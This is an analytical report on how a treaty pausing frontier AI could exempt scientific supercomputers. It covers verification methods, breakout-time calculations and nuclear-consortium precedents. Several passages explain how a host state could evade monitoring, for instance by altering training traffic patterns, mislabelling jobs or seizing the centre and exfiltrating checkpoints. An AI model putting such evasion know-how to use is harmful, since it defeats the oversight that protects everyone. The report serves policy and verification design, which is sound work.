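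The Department of Energy supported the Cray sale but opposed selling several smaller machines to individual universities. It reasoned that a scientist working on a bomb would be less likely to be caught using a small in-house computer than a large shared one. The same reasoning favours putting exempt computing in a few large centres, provided somebody monitors them.

In a second Israeli case, Cray applied to sell a machine of 2,625 MTOPS to Israel's defence ministry for a secret location, reportedly to make and break codes. In October 1995 experts from five American agencies voted against the sale because they could not verify how Israel would use the computer. The US government then raised the threshold to 7,000 MTOPS, so the machine no longer needed a safeguard plan and the sale went ahead, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. The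 Wisconsin Project, which Milhollin directed, opposed such exports and relied on unnamed officials for much of its account. If the account is right, the government approved the sale without solving the verification problem its experts had raised.

### What the old checks could establish

In these cases, inspectors could establish that a machine was in the right place and had not been expanded, who had accounts on it, and which programs those people said they were running, but rarely what a calculation was for. In the aircraft example, this is because aircraft and missile designers solve the same airflow equations, so the computer does nearly the same work for both, and the difference is the shape the user enters.

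It should be much easier to tell a traditional simulation from AI training than to tell a permitted AI model from a forbidden one. Simulation and training differ in their arithmetic, their use of memory and the way their chips communicate, but an inspector relying on logs, power readings or a site visit could easily confuse a protein model with a language model. A centre that trained no neural networks would therefore be much easier to inspect than one that trained only approved ones.

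The record is also a limited guide to how checks on an exempt centre would work. American inspectors mostly checked foreign machines on behalf of a government that could refuse the next sale, whereas an exempt centre would already have its computer and its members would be checking one another.

### The methods in the MIRI draft

Article VII of the MIRI draft would go much further than the export licences. States would accept continuous, on-site verification of how their declared clusters use their chips. The draft lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, declarations by the operator, and repeated runs of declared work, and the treaty's technical agency could add other methods. Scher and colleagues describe research on verifying AI as nascent, and their commentary is mainly about distinguishing training new models from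 running finished ones. Verifying the work of an exempt scientific centre would require methods that can also recognise simulations.

Checks would start with the operator's declaration, which would state the user, program, number of chips, running time and purpose of each large job. The declaration alone proves nothing, but inspectors can test its claims. It would also reveal which groups are working on which problems, information a company might not want to share.

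Resident inspectors and cameras can confirm that the chips match the register and that nobody has added cables or removed equipment. Scher and colleagues mention two precedents. The American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Guards and cameras can't show whether a chip is simulating clouds or training a language model. Inspectors who know the centre's programs could do better by asking about jobs that look odd, as Christidis perhaps did. Resident inspectors would also learn the building's layout and security arrangements, which matters more at a military site than at a university.

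Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, because current remote monitoring probably has weaknesses that a chip's owner could exploit. They think secure devices on the chips would take two to five years to develop, and fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two. Such a device could count low-precision operations, which are a sign of AI training, and the count would reveal almost nothing about a user's research. The count would be less useful at a centre with permission to train models, and some simulations now also use lower precision to save time.

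### Power and network measurements

Meters outside the chips could show whether a job behaves as declared. Training often keeps chips close to their maximum power, while many simulations draw less because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Network traffic is more informative, because chips running a grid simulation exchange small batches of edge values frequently, while chips in training exchange very large sets of corrections less often to average them.

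Suppose that each chip in a weather model handles a cube with 100 boxes along each side and ten 8-byte values in every box. At each step it sends the values on its six faces:

6 × 100² × 10 × 8 bytes = 4.8 megabytes

Now suppose that the same chips train a model with 70 billion parameters, with each copy of the model spread over 64 chips and two bytes for each correction. A common method of averaging makes each chip send its share about twice:

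2 × (7 × 10^10) × 2 bytes ÷ 64 ≈ 4.4 gigabytes

Each training exchange is about 900 times as large. But if the simulation takes 20 steps a second and the training averages its corrections every ten seconds, the simulation's traffic averages 96 megabytes a second and the training's about 440, less than five times as much. An inspector who saw only the monthly total could confuse the two, but would have a much better chance of telling them apart after seeing the traffic second by second and which chips were exchanging data.

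In some simulations, each chip has to exchange data with many others, not only its neighbours. ECMWF's main forecasting model does this because it repeatedly converts the weather over the whole globe into a set of waves and back. Inspectors would need to learn the normal communication pattern of each major program, and an operator who wanted to hide training could alter the training's pattern, though it would then run somewhat slower.

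Machine-learning software could sort jobs by these patterns, but its error rate on ordinary users' jobs would be a poor guide to how well it would detect a government disguising its work. Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms at a busy centre. If a centre ran 100,000 simulations a year and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them as training, inspectors would get 1,000 false alarms a year, or about 19 a week, and might soon stop taking them seriously.

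Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by ignoring projects too small to matter. On the assumptions behind the MIRI threshold, one H100 would take about 2,800 hours to perform 10^22 FLOP. If inspectors added up the jobs in each project and only 500 projects a year passed 10^22 FLOP, the same error rate would produce five false alarms, and specialists could investigate each one properly. These numbers are illustrative, and a real centre would have to measure its own.

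Power and traffic records reveal much less about users than their code does. Someone who studied the records might learn when an aircraft company was busy and how large its simulations were, but probably not the shape of the wing it was designing.

### Re-running declared work

The strongest check on the list is to rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. If the centre claims that its chips spent Tuesday afternoon simulating the Atlantic, inspectors can take the state saved at two o'clock, run the declared program for an hour and compare the result with the state saved at three. An operator who had used that hour for training would not have a genuine three o'clock state from the simulation.

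Inspectors would choose the hours at random, after the operator had handed over its records. If a fraction *f* of the machine's time is falsely declared and they check *k* hours, the chance that they choose at least one false hour is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

A forbidden run would take 28 hours on 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.9 per cent of a 30-day month. To have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of those hours, inspectors would have to check 76 hours of the month, which would take more than a tenth of the machine's time. If the centre saved the state of its runs every ten minutes, inspectors could check 76 ten-minute periods instead, which would take less than two per cent. The 1.25 km ICON model would then produce about 2.5 petabytes of saved states a day, but the centre could delete most of them once inspectors had chosen which of that day's periods to check.

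Spreading the theft over a year would delay its discovery but would not otherwise help the operator much. The false share of each month's computing would be smaller, but inspectors who kept checking 76 periods a month would still have about a 95 per cent chance of choosing a false one by the end of the year.

Repeating a run exactly is hard because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. In a weather model, these differences grow until the forecasts no longer agree. Inspectors would have to compare short periods within a tolerance or make users run their programs in a fixed order, which could slow the programs down. They would also need to time the repeat, because if a job finished in half the declared time, the other half would be unexplained. To show that the results were new, they would need inputs that the operator could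 not have known in advance, such as that day's weather observations.

A successful repeat shows that the chips ran the declared program, but that program could still break the rules by containing a hidden training routine. An expert therefore has to read the code or confirm that it matches a version already approved. To protect a company's secrets, the centre could run the repeat on a sealed system that showed inspectors only whether the results matched, but someone trusted would still have to examine the program.

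Using several methods together should catch more than any one of them. If traffic analysis missed ten per cent of hidden training runs and re-running missed five per cent, using both would miss one run in 200, provided their failures were unrelated. A careful violator would look for a disguise that worked against both, so the true share missed would be higher.

### Lighter and heavier checks

Under Article VII(5), the agency can vary its methods according to how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. The draft does not specify which methods apply to which kinds of site. The table gives one possible arrangement for exempt scientific sites, inferred from the methods' strengths and weaknesses.

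| Site | Main difficulty | Suitable checks | What users reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service with a few regular programs | Little, since unusual work stands out | Meters, cameras, logs and occasional repeats | Job records |
| Shared centre with hundreds of simulation projects | Many unfamiliar programs | Resident inspectors, declarations for all large projects and frequent repeats | Code and inputs of the jobs that inspectors choose |
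| Centre that also trains scientific AI models | Permitted and forbidden training look alike | All of these, and review of training data and finished models | Code, data and models |
| Weapons laboratory | Inspectors cannot examine the work | Meters and automated devices | Very little |

A weather service is easy to check partly because it publishes its forecasts on a timetable. If it diverted its whole machine from forecasting for 28 hours, several forecasts would be late or missing, and its users would complain. Most research centres have no such timetable, so a delayed paper on galaxy formation would not raise suspicion.

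Under the draft, sensitive sites would have more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues argue that armies and intelligence agencies might otherwise reject the agreement, although they concede that different treatment could look unfair. This is risky for an exempt machine, because a government could get lighter inspection by declaring a site sensitive, and inspectors would know about as much as the American experts knew about the Israeli site. A sounder rule would allow secrecy only below the size limit. A laboratory that wanted a larger machine would have to accept re-runs and code review, or do without the exemption.

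In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) proposed that the United States and Russia start with less than total control and build trust through small steps, because a country under complete control never gets the chance to show good faith. One of the Russian authors headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. IBM later admitted illegally selling computers to the same laboratory and paid an $8.5 million fine. Gradual trust may be reasonable when each step risks little, but one undetected run on an exempt machine could be enough to produce a forbidden model.

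### Diversion and breakout

All these methods work best against covert diversion, in which a state secretly uses the centre for forbidden work while claiming to keep the agreement. Such a state needs to avoid discovery, so a good chance of being caught may deter it. The checks have to be frequent. Christidis reported every three months, and in that time a machine with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete 78 forbidden runs of 28 hours.

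In an overt breakout, the state no longer cares whether anyone finds out. Its police might remove the inspectors, cover the cameras and take over the administrators' accounts. The other members would learn from this that something was wrong, probably within minutes if the cameras and meters had been sending data continuously. Visiting inspectors would give much slower warning. The MIRI draft suggests that a team should be able to get from an international airport to a declared site within 12 hours, and a team that first had to fly in could arrive after much of a 28-hour run was over.

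The warning's usefulness depends on how quickly the other members can respond, because the inspectors cannot keep control of the building until they do. The draft requires a state to switch off chips that the agency can no longer verify, but a state in open breach would ignore the order unless the hardware itself could enforce it. Cray had the same difficulty with its machine in Tel Aviv. The company said its staff would always have access to the computer, but admitted that it could not disable the machine if Israel used it for something else.

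## How quickly an exempt centre could train a forbidden model

Whether the other members could act in time depends on how long the forbidden training would take. The calculation is simple, but two of its inputs are very uncertain: how much computation makes a model dangerous, and how fast a hurried team could get the machine to run.

### Breakout time

Breakout time runs from a government's decision to break the agreement to the completion of the forbidden model. It consists of a preparation time, *P*, and a running time:

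*B* = *P* + *C*/(*N* × *p* × *u*)

Here *C* is the number of operations the training needs, *N* is the number of chips, *p* is the top speed of each chip and *u* is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Let *D* be the time the other members take to detect the breach, counted from the same decision, and *R* the time they then need to stop it. They can prevent the breakout only if:

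*D* + *R* < *B*

Preparation time protects the other members less than the formula implies. A government can collect the data, write the code and test it on a small legal cluster without anyone noticing. Those months lengthen *D* as much as *B*, so they give the other members no extra time to respond. The others still have to notice the run and stop it before it finishes. Negotiators should therefore count only running time when they limit the size of exempt machines, unless they are confident that inspectors would see the preparations.

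### A machine the size of JUPITER

JUPITER, the German supercomputer that ran the 1.25 km climate model, has about 6,000 nodes with four chips each, according to RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025). That makes it equivalent to about 24,000 H100s by speed. By memory it is equivalent to nearly 29,000, because each chip's H100 processor has 96 GB, according to von St. Vieth's *JUPITER* (2025). As a check, 24,000 H100s could in theory perform about 47 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second, and RIKEN's slides list JUPITER at more than 40 × 10^18.

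The MIRI draft assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the theoretical speed, which gives 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip and 2.37 × 10^19 for the whole machine. The running times are:

10^24 ÷ (2.37 × 10^19) ≈ 42,000 seconds, or 12 hours

10^26 ÷ (2.37 × 10^19) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or 49 days

5 × 10^26 ÷ (2.37 × 10^19) ≈ 21 million seconds, or 244 days

The smallest of these runs is at the limit the draft would set. The largest is about the size that outside analysts estimate for Grok 4's training run. The American company xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken it.

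Scher and colleagues call their assumptions about speed "realistic but optimistic", and published training runs have been slower. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). That is about a fifth of the chip's 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a run on newer NVIDIA chips reached 21 per cent of the 16-bit peak during steady running, and 18 per cent after counting the slow periods after each restart. The table applies these fractions to 24,000 H100-equivalents.

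| Speed of each chip | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: 50% of the 8-bit peak | 12 hours | 49 days | 244 days |
| Llama 3.1: about 40% of the 16-bit peak | 29 hours | 122 days | 1.7 years |
| Beam: 18% of the 16-bit peak | 65 hours | 271 days | 3.7 years |

Negotiators would do better to use the draft's figure, even though few teams reach that speed. If it is too high, researchers get a smaller machine than they could safely have, but assuming too low a speed risks a forbidden run finishing before anyone can stop it.

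### Language models on scientific machines

These times apply only if a computer built for science can train a large language model. Researchers have trained such models on two of the machines that climate scientists and physicists use.

In December 2024 a team led from German and American institutions trained a language model on Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*). The team used 4,096 of Frontier's graphics processors, which make up a twentieth of the machine and together equal about 800 H100s. It trained the model in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, whenever computing time was available. The model has only 3.5 billion parameters, but it passes each word through some of its layers many times, so training it took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion. At the speeds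 the team reported, training on 795 billion tokens required about eight days of computing and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the draft's limit.

Two earlier attempts had failed, one because the model's internal representations of different words became almost identical, and the other because the model learned to ignore its own repeated steps. Both problems came from the unusual design, so a government in a hurry could probably avoid them by copying an established design. The network was a more general obstacle. Each processor performed 109 trillion operations a second when a single node worked alone, but only 52 to 64 trillion when all 4,096 processors worked together, and the team had to write its own communication code to work around a fault in the interconnect.

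The other machine is Alps, in Switzerland, whose main section has 10,752 chips of the same type as JUPITER's. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe how Swiss institutions used up to 4,096 of them in 2025 to train Apertus, a general language model with 70 billion parameters. The run lasted about three months and took more than six million chip-hours. At the reported 723 tokens a second for each chip, that comes to roughly 15 trillion tokens, and the usual rule of thumb gives:

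6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training Apertus thus took six times the computation the MIRI draft would permit and used a quarter to two-fifths of a public scientific computer. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre provided the machine time as a research grant, according to the acknowledgements in *Apertus* (2025). Each chip achieved about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, slightly less than a third of the speed the draft assumes. At that rate JUPITER would reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 hours instead of 12.

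The Swiss engineers had to fix many problems before the run was steady. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, so the team moved the training data to faster disks. A fault in the operating system crashed nodes during long jobs, and another in NVIDIA's software made large jobs almost certain to fail at the start. Control messages also got stuck behind ordinary traffic on the network. The project began in early 2025 and released its model that September, so a centre attempting this for the first time might need months of preparation.

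A second attempt should take less preparation, because the centre has made some of the fixes part of its normal service. This is a security argument for exempting only centres that run simulations. If a centre trains permitted AI models, its staff learn to keep thousands of chips working on a single training run, and a government that took over the centre would get working software as well as the hardware. insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) describes the machine as suitable for training the largest AI models, so its operators will learn the same skills.

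The operators of Alps can convert it from science to AI without rewiring it. They run weather forecasting, simulation and machine learning on separate groups of nodes, and can move a node between groups by changing its label and reconfiguring its software. They did this during the Apertus project to speed up training. Anyone with the administrators' passwords could reassign most of the machine's nodes in the same way.

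A forbidden run would also produce a useful model before it ended. The Apertus team saved a copy of its model every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale. If the other members cut the power after 200 of the 244 days, the state would still have a model with four-fifths of its training, and could continue training it on any other large cluster it controlled. Stopping the machine after the run is complete would achieve very little, because a finished model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB, which a 10-gigabit line can send elsewhere in two minutes.

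### How large an exempt machine could be

Turning the formula round gives the largest machine that leaves the other members a chosen amount of time. If the running time must be at least *T*, then:

*N* = *C*/(*T* × *p* × *u*)

The table gives the approximate number of H100-equivalents, using the draft's assumptions about speed. Each row is a possible danger line, meaning the amount of training computation at which a model becomes dangerous enough that the agreement has failed.

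| Danger line | At least 30 days | At least 1 year | At least 2 years | At least 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 390 | 32 | 16 | 11 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 320 | 160 | 110 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 195,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 5,300 |

Suppose the other members want an exempt centre to need at least a year to train a model that reaches the danger line. If the line is 10^24 FLOP, the centre may hold only 32 chips, twice what the draft lets anyone own without monitoring, and no climate centre would apply for a licence for that. If the line is 10^26, the centre may hold 3,200 chips. The climate model would still fit in memory, but the 30-year simulation at 1.25 km would take about 230 days, compared with 75 days on 20,480 chips. If the line is 5 × 10^26, the centre may hold 16,000 chips, and the simulation would take about 83 days.

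The scientific value of an exemption therefore depends heavily on where the danger line lies, and nobody knows where it is. Scher and colleagues set the draft's legal limit at 10^24 FLOP because that is below the level at which they expect models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and it leaves a margin for better methods. They count between 50 and 100 models that had passed this limit by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. A government that seized a supercomputer to train one more model of that size by known methods would break the agreement but gain little. For a single run of this kind, a danger line well above the legal limit seems more realistic.

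In the 244 days that JUPITER would need for a single run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a government could instead do 500 runs of 10^24 FLOP, one after another, to look for more efficient methods. A laboratory that found such methods could then reach the danger line with much less computation than the formula assumes.

### Better algorithms, existing models and several centres

If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, a model that takes JUPITER 244 days to train now would take it 81 days after one year, 27 after two and nine after three. The size limit would shrink at the same rate. A machine with 16,000 chips might be safe when it opened, but five years later the limit would be about 66 chips.

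The safety of an exempt centre would therefore depend heavily on the MIRI draft's ban on research into better algorithms. If the computation needed to train a forbidden model fell gradually, the members would have time to remove chips, but progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A secret advance of that size would cut the centre's training time from 244 days to 34, while the other members might still believe it needed eight months.

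Existing models shorten the time because a government can continue training one instead of starting again. The Swiss team did this for its next release, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts the further training of the 70-billion-parameter model at 1.5 million chip-hours, about a quarter of the original run's total. Starting from a model that already contains useful training worth *E* operations reduces the computation needed from *C* to roughly *C* − *E*. A state that already had a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP would need 49 days on JUPITER to reach 5 × 10^26, instead of 244.

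The subtraction is crude, because further training may improve a model less, or sometimes more, than the same amount of computation would in a fresh run. The danger also depends on which models the host state could obtain. Any state can download published models, and the draft limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP because nobody can recall them. JUPITER could reach that limit in 70 minutes. A state that is home to a leading AI company might be able to start from a far better model.

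These effects multiply. One year of algorithmic progress and a starting model that saves four-fifths of the work would together cut the training time from 244 days to 16.

Trial runs would lengthen a forbidden project. *Apertus 1.5* records training runs totalling about two million chip-hours, but the project's allocation was nine million, which also had to cover experiments, testing and later refinement. If a forbidden project had the same ratio, it would need more than four times the computation of its final run. It could do some of the trials beforehand on legal clusters, but those trials would not reveal every fault that appears on thousands of chips.

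A state or alliance that controlled several exempt centres could also train a forbidden model by using them together. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), limits on training computation work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are harmless. The paper warns that the limits would fail if developers learned to train a dangerous model across many clusters that were each permitted. The warning is about small, unmonitored clusters, but it applies more strongly to exempt centres because a handful of them would be enough.

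Three centres with 16,000 chips each, which would individually need a year to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, could reach it together in about 174 days if long-distance links let them work at 70 per cent efficiency. Even without such links, two centres could test methods while the third did the main run. The size limit should therefore apply to the combined total of exempt chips that one state or close alliance could control. Six centres in six rival countries would pose much less danger than six in one country.

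### Gathering dispersed chips instead

Without an exempt centre, a state that broke the agreement would have to find its chips elsewhere. The added danger of the exemption is therefore how much the centre shortens the state's breakout time.

Under a cap that prohibits large clusters, a state's chips would be spread over many small sites. The state could try to train a forbidden model across those sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that doing so secretly would require tens of thousands of sites and would very probably be discovered. A state that no longer cared about secrecy would more likely move the chips into one building.

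The best-known fast build is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) report in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* that it reached full capacity in four months. Ordinary large data centres take one to two years to fill. Khashab and colleagues think the network may be the hardest part to get working quickly. The largest clusters have hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables, and some fail because of dust from the construction site. Operators must find and switch off the bad links, since a few slow connections can hold up every chip in the run.

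NVIDIA sells networks for such clusters, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty. But the teams on Alps and Frontier both had trouble with networks that were already built and in daily use, which supports NVIDIA's view.

A state with 24,000 dispersed chips would need about 120 days to assemble them into a machine like JUPITER if it worked as quickly as the builders of Colossus. An exempt centre would remove that delay, cutting the total time for a run of 10^24 FLOP from about 120 days to 12 hours, and for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from 364 days to 244. The saving is about four months in both cases, but for the smaller run that is nearly all the time the other members have before it finishes.

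The result changes if the state has many more chips. If it had 100,000 to assemble into a cluster, it would finish the larger run in 179 days, sooner than it could on the exempt centre alone. Its fastest option would be to start training at the centre immediately, build the bigger cluster in the meantime, and move the partly trained model there when the cluster was ready. That would take about 150 days, so using the centre would save the state about a month.

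Four months may be too short an estimate for a state breaking the agreement. Colossus had a willing owner, new equipment and help from its suppliers, while such a state would be taking chips from scattered offices and laboratories and might lose access to foreign parts. But it could construct the building and power supply in advance and claim they were for another purpose.

Reassembly would also be easier to see. Lorries would have to collect chips from hundreds or thousands of addresses, and under a rule like the MIRI draft's, each transfer would need notice and approval. The other members could discover the breach weeks before any training began. An exempt centre removes both this warning and the time spent on building, which worsens both sides of the safety condition.

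### Where large commercial data centres remain

An exempt centre adds to whatever computing its host state could already use. If the state has *M* chips linked for training and can add the centre's *N*, the running time falls to *M*/(*M* + *N*) of what it was. The table shows the effect of adding 24,000 chips to other large clusters for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming the state could combine the machines without losing speed.

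| Other chips the host state has linked | Running time without the centre | Running time with the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 days | 5.7 days |
| 100,000 | 59 days | 47 days |
| 10,000 | 1.6 years | 172 days |
| 16 | About 1,000 years, unless it gathers more | 244 days |

An exempt scientific machine adds little breakout risk if large commercial data centres are still running. A government with a million linked chips at home would have little reason to seize a climate supercomputer. The MIRI draft would keep such data centres running under inspection, so scientific centres would be a small part of the breakout risk under it. A European gigafactory with 100,000 chips, for example, would be a greater danger than JUPITER.

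If the cap limits every other cluster to sixteen chips, the exempt centre is the only large machine the state could use without first spending months building one. An exemption is therefore most dangerous under a low cap, which is also when scientists would need it most. Negotiators can't assess the danger until they know what the rest of the agreement allows.

The relevant chips are those within the host state's reach. If the United States and China kept their commercial data centres but the exempt machine stood in a small country with none, the machine would add almost nothing to the two powers' capacity and a great deal to the host's. This is a drawback of choosing a neutral site to keep the centre away from the states with the most AI expertise. How serious it is depends on whether the host could take control of the centre and find people able to use it.

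### A target of two to three years

The agreement's members would still have to decide how much breakout time they want. A proposal published in September 2026 would set the limits of an AI pause so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The proposal counts a model as gravely dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable someone to carry out a biological weapons attack.

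The proposal aims for a breakout time, the time an exempt centre would need to train a forbidden model, of at least one year, because governments and international bodies react slowly and many hold their most senior meetings only once a year. It follows the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. AI may need a longer target because its progress is harder to predict. A capable AI model helps researchers build the next one, so progress may be fastest near the end, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up enriching the rest. If the estimate of breakout time were too high by a factor of three, a three-year target would still leave one year, while a one-year target would leave four months.

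The one-year minimum is arbitrary, but there is good reason to allow for error. Llama 3.1's measured speed differs from the MIRI assumption by a factor of two and a half, and a year of algorithmic progress changes the computation needed by a factor of three. Both estimates would have to be much more accurate before a target of exactly one year gave any assurance.

The target covers everything a state would have to do, including research, while the formula for running time covers only the final training. Applying the target to running time alone is therefore cautious. With a danger line of 10^24 FLOP, a two-year target allows a centre only sixteen chips. With a line of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a two-year target allows 8,000 chips and a three-year target allows 5,300. A centre in that range could do the 30-year climate simulation at 1.25 km in about four to five months, so with a danger line that high,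 the target would not rule out the most demanding climate research.

Reaching the target might also mean giving up existing models. The proposal estimates that, at the current pace, AI is one to two years from improving itself without help. It therefore favours destroying at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, so that a violator would have to start further back. An agreement that kept a stronger model in use would need a lower limit on chips to preserve the same breakout time.

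Scher and colleagues accept a shorter breakout time in return for keeping chips in use. They write that if states dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They doubt that the extra time is worth the loss of useful AI, and expect good verification and a firm will to enforce the agreement to be enough. Their reasoning is weaker for a machine that could complete a forbidden run in 12 hours, because even a determined coalition needs time to decide and act.

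The September proposal would also let the authority in charge tighten the limits at once if someone leaked a better training method or published a powerful model. A scientific centre's licence could therefore shrink while its computer was still in use. If a leaked method cut the necessary computation to a third, a centre that had opened with 8,000 chips, on a two-year target and a danger line of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have to disconnect more than 5,000 of them.

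## Whether multinational ownership would stop a host state

A limit on chips slows a breakout but doesn't stop the host state's police from entering the building. Supporters of shared centres expect common ownership to help prevent this. They assume that foreign staff would notice if the host misused the machine, that the host would hesitate to seize property partly owned by other states, and that the other owners would respond in time.

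The second premise could prevent a breakout by itself. The first and third work only together, because it is no use noticing a seizure that nobody can stop. Suppose common ownership dissuades the host with probability *h*. If it goes ahead anyway, the others notice with probability *n* and, having noticed, stop it in time with probability *r*. The chance that a host tempted to break out succeeds is:

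(1 − *h*) × (1 − *n* × *r*)

If *h* is 0.2, *n* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.1, the host succeeds 73 per cent of the time. Better monitoring that raises *n* to 0.99 lowers this only to 72 per cent, but raising *r* to 0.5 instead lowers it to 44 per cent. These values are invented, and *h* would probably rise with *r*, since a host that expects to fail is less likely to try.

Governments have tested parts of this argument on uranium enrichment, where, as with supercomputers, the owner can use permitted equipment for forbidden work. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment plants raise this to about 3.5 per cent for most power stations, and the same machines can raise it to the roughly 93 per cent that bomb-makers prefer.

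### The IAEA's experts on shared plants

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, asked a group of experts whether states should share such plants. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), finds that partners who work side by side can watch one another, that inspectors have fewer sites to cover, and that joint ownership may make breakout harder.

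The experts also describe how a host could break out anyway, by creating a political emergency, expelling the foreign staff, leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and running the plant alone. They consider shared plants better protected than national ones if foreigners help to run them and the partners' activities are intertwined. A breakout would at least alienate the partners and might bring retaliation. The experts hope it would also warn other governments within "the 3 months necessary to do something about it".

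Two of their qualifications apply to computing. A mixed staff makes secret misuse less likely only if its members do not collude, so a centre owned by ten close allies might be less safe than one owned by three rivals. A declared plant can also help a host conceal a secret one, because it explains the host's purchases and expertise. An exempt computing centre would likewise give the host an innocent reason to train engineers and import spare chips.

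The experts suggest that the IAEA might inspect shared plants less, since foreign staff are already watching. An exempt computing centre should not get this concession, because workers in an enrichment plant all handle the same process, while a climate scientist has no reason to look at another user's job.

### Urenco and Eurodif

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate heavier atoms from lighter ones. Their main reason was commercial, but a plant in West Germany was politically sensitive, so the first German-owned capacity went to the Netherlands, under an international team. A committee of the three governments controls security, technology transfers and the choice of customers, while managers run the business.

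No host state has ever seized a Urenco enrichment plant to make nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that multinational ownership would stop a host state, because Britain already had nuclear weapons and Germany and the Netherlands relied on American protection, so none of them had much reason to seize a plant.

Sharing did let the technology leak. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, where he translated secret centrifuge documents. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious, as the first premise predicts, and warned his superiors, but nobody acted in time. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

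Urenco has since separated the use of its machines from knowledge of how they work. When it planned a plant in the United States, the arrangement let the country host the plant without access to the sensitive technology. Sealing equipment in this way protects its design but doesn't restrict its use, so the host of an exempt computing centre could train a model on 20,000 chips without knowing how to make them.

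Urenco's division of labour also protects it. After a 1993 reorganisation, it concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. According to the IAEA report, a country that left could keep its plant running but would struggle to make new centrifuges. A computing centre could divide its work in the same way, with spare parts in one country and system software in another. The host would then find it hard to expand the machine or keep it maintained over several years, but a host that needs it for only a few months could manage without doing either.

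Eurodif, the other consortium, kept the technology in one country. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran financed a single plant in France and were to take enriched uranium in proportion to their investment. Only France knew how to make the porous barriers the process depended on, and French managers ran the plant. The experts thought this was a better model than Urenco for preventing the spread of weapons, because the foreign partners learned nothing they could use at home.

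But it gave those partners little power. Italy had to take and pay for uranium it could not use. After its 1979 revolution, Iran fell out with France over Iran's loan to the project and its right to enriched uranium. Iran never received any uranium from the plant, though it eventually recovered most of its investment. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that a share in a foreign plant does not guarantee supply.

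A shared supercomputer modelled on Eurodif, with the host running everything, would give its foreign owners no protection against the host. This arrangement would suit a host that the other owners already trusted, or one with so much computing power that the extra machine made no difference.

### Fordow as a research centre

Fordow is an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement it held about 3,000 centrifuges, 700 of which were enriching uranium, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Under the agreement's technical terms, in EEAS's *Annex I*, Iran would convert the plant into a "nuclear, physics, and technology centre" and encourage foreign researchers to work there. For 15 years Iran would not enrich uranium or keep nuclear material there, and IAEA inspectors could visit daily.

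Iran could keep 1,044 centrifuges there, in six linked groups called cascades. Russia would help it convert two of the cascades to produce stable isotopes, non-radioactive forms of elements with uses in medicine and industry. The table compares these terms with what inspectors found when Iran stopped following them.

| Cascades | Centrifuges | Terms of the 2015 agreement | Condition on 6 November 2019 |
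|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 348 | Russia and Iran convert them to make stable isotopes | Not yet converted |
| Two | 348 | They keep spinning without uranium until the conversion is complete | Iran had connected a cylinder of uranium |
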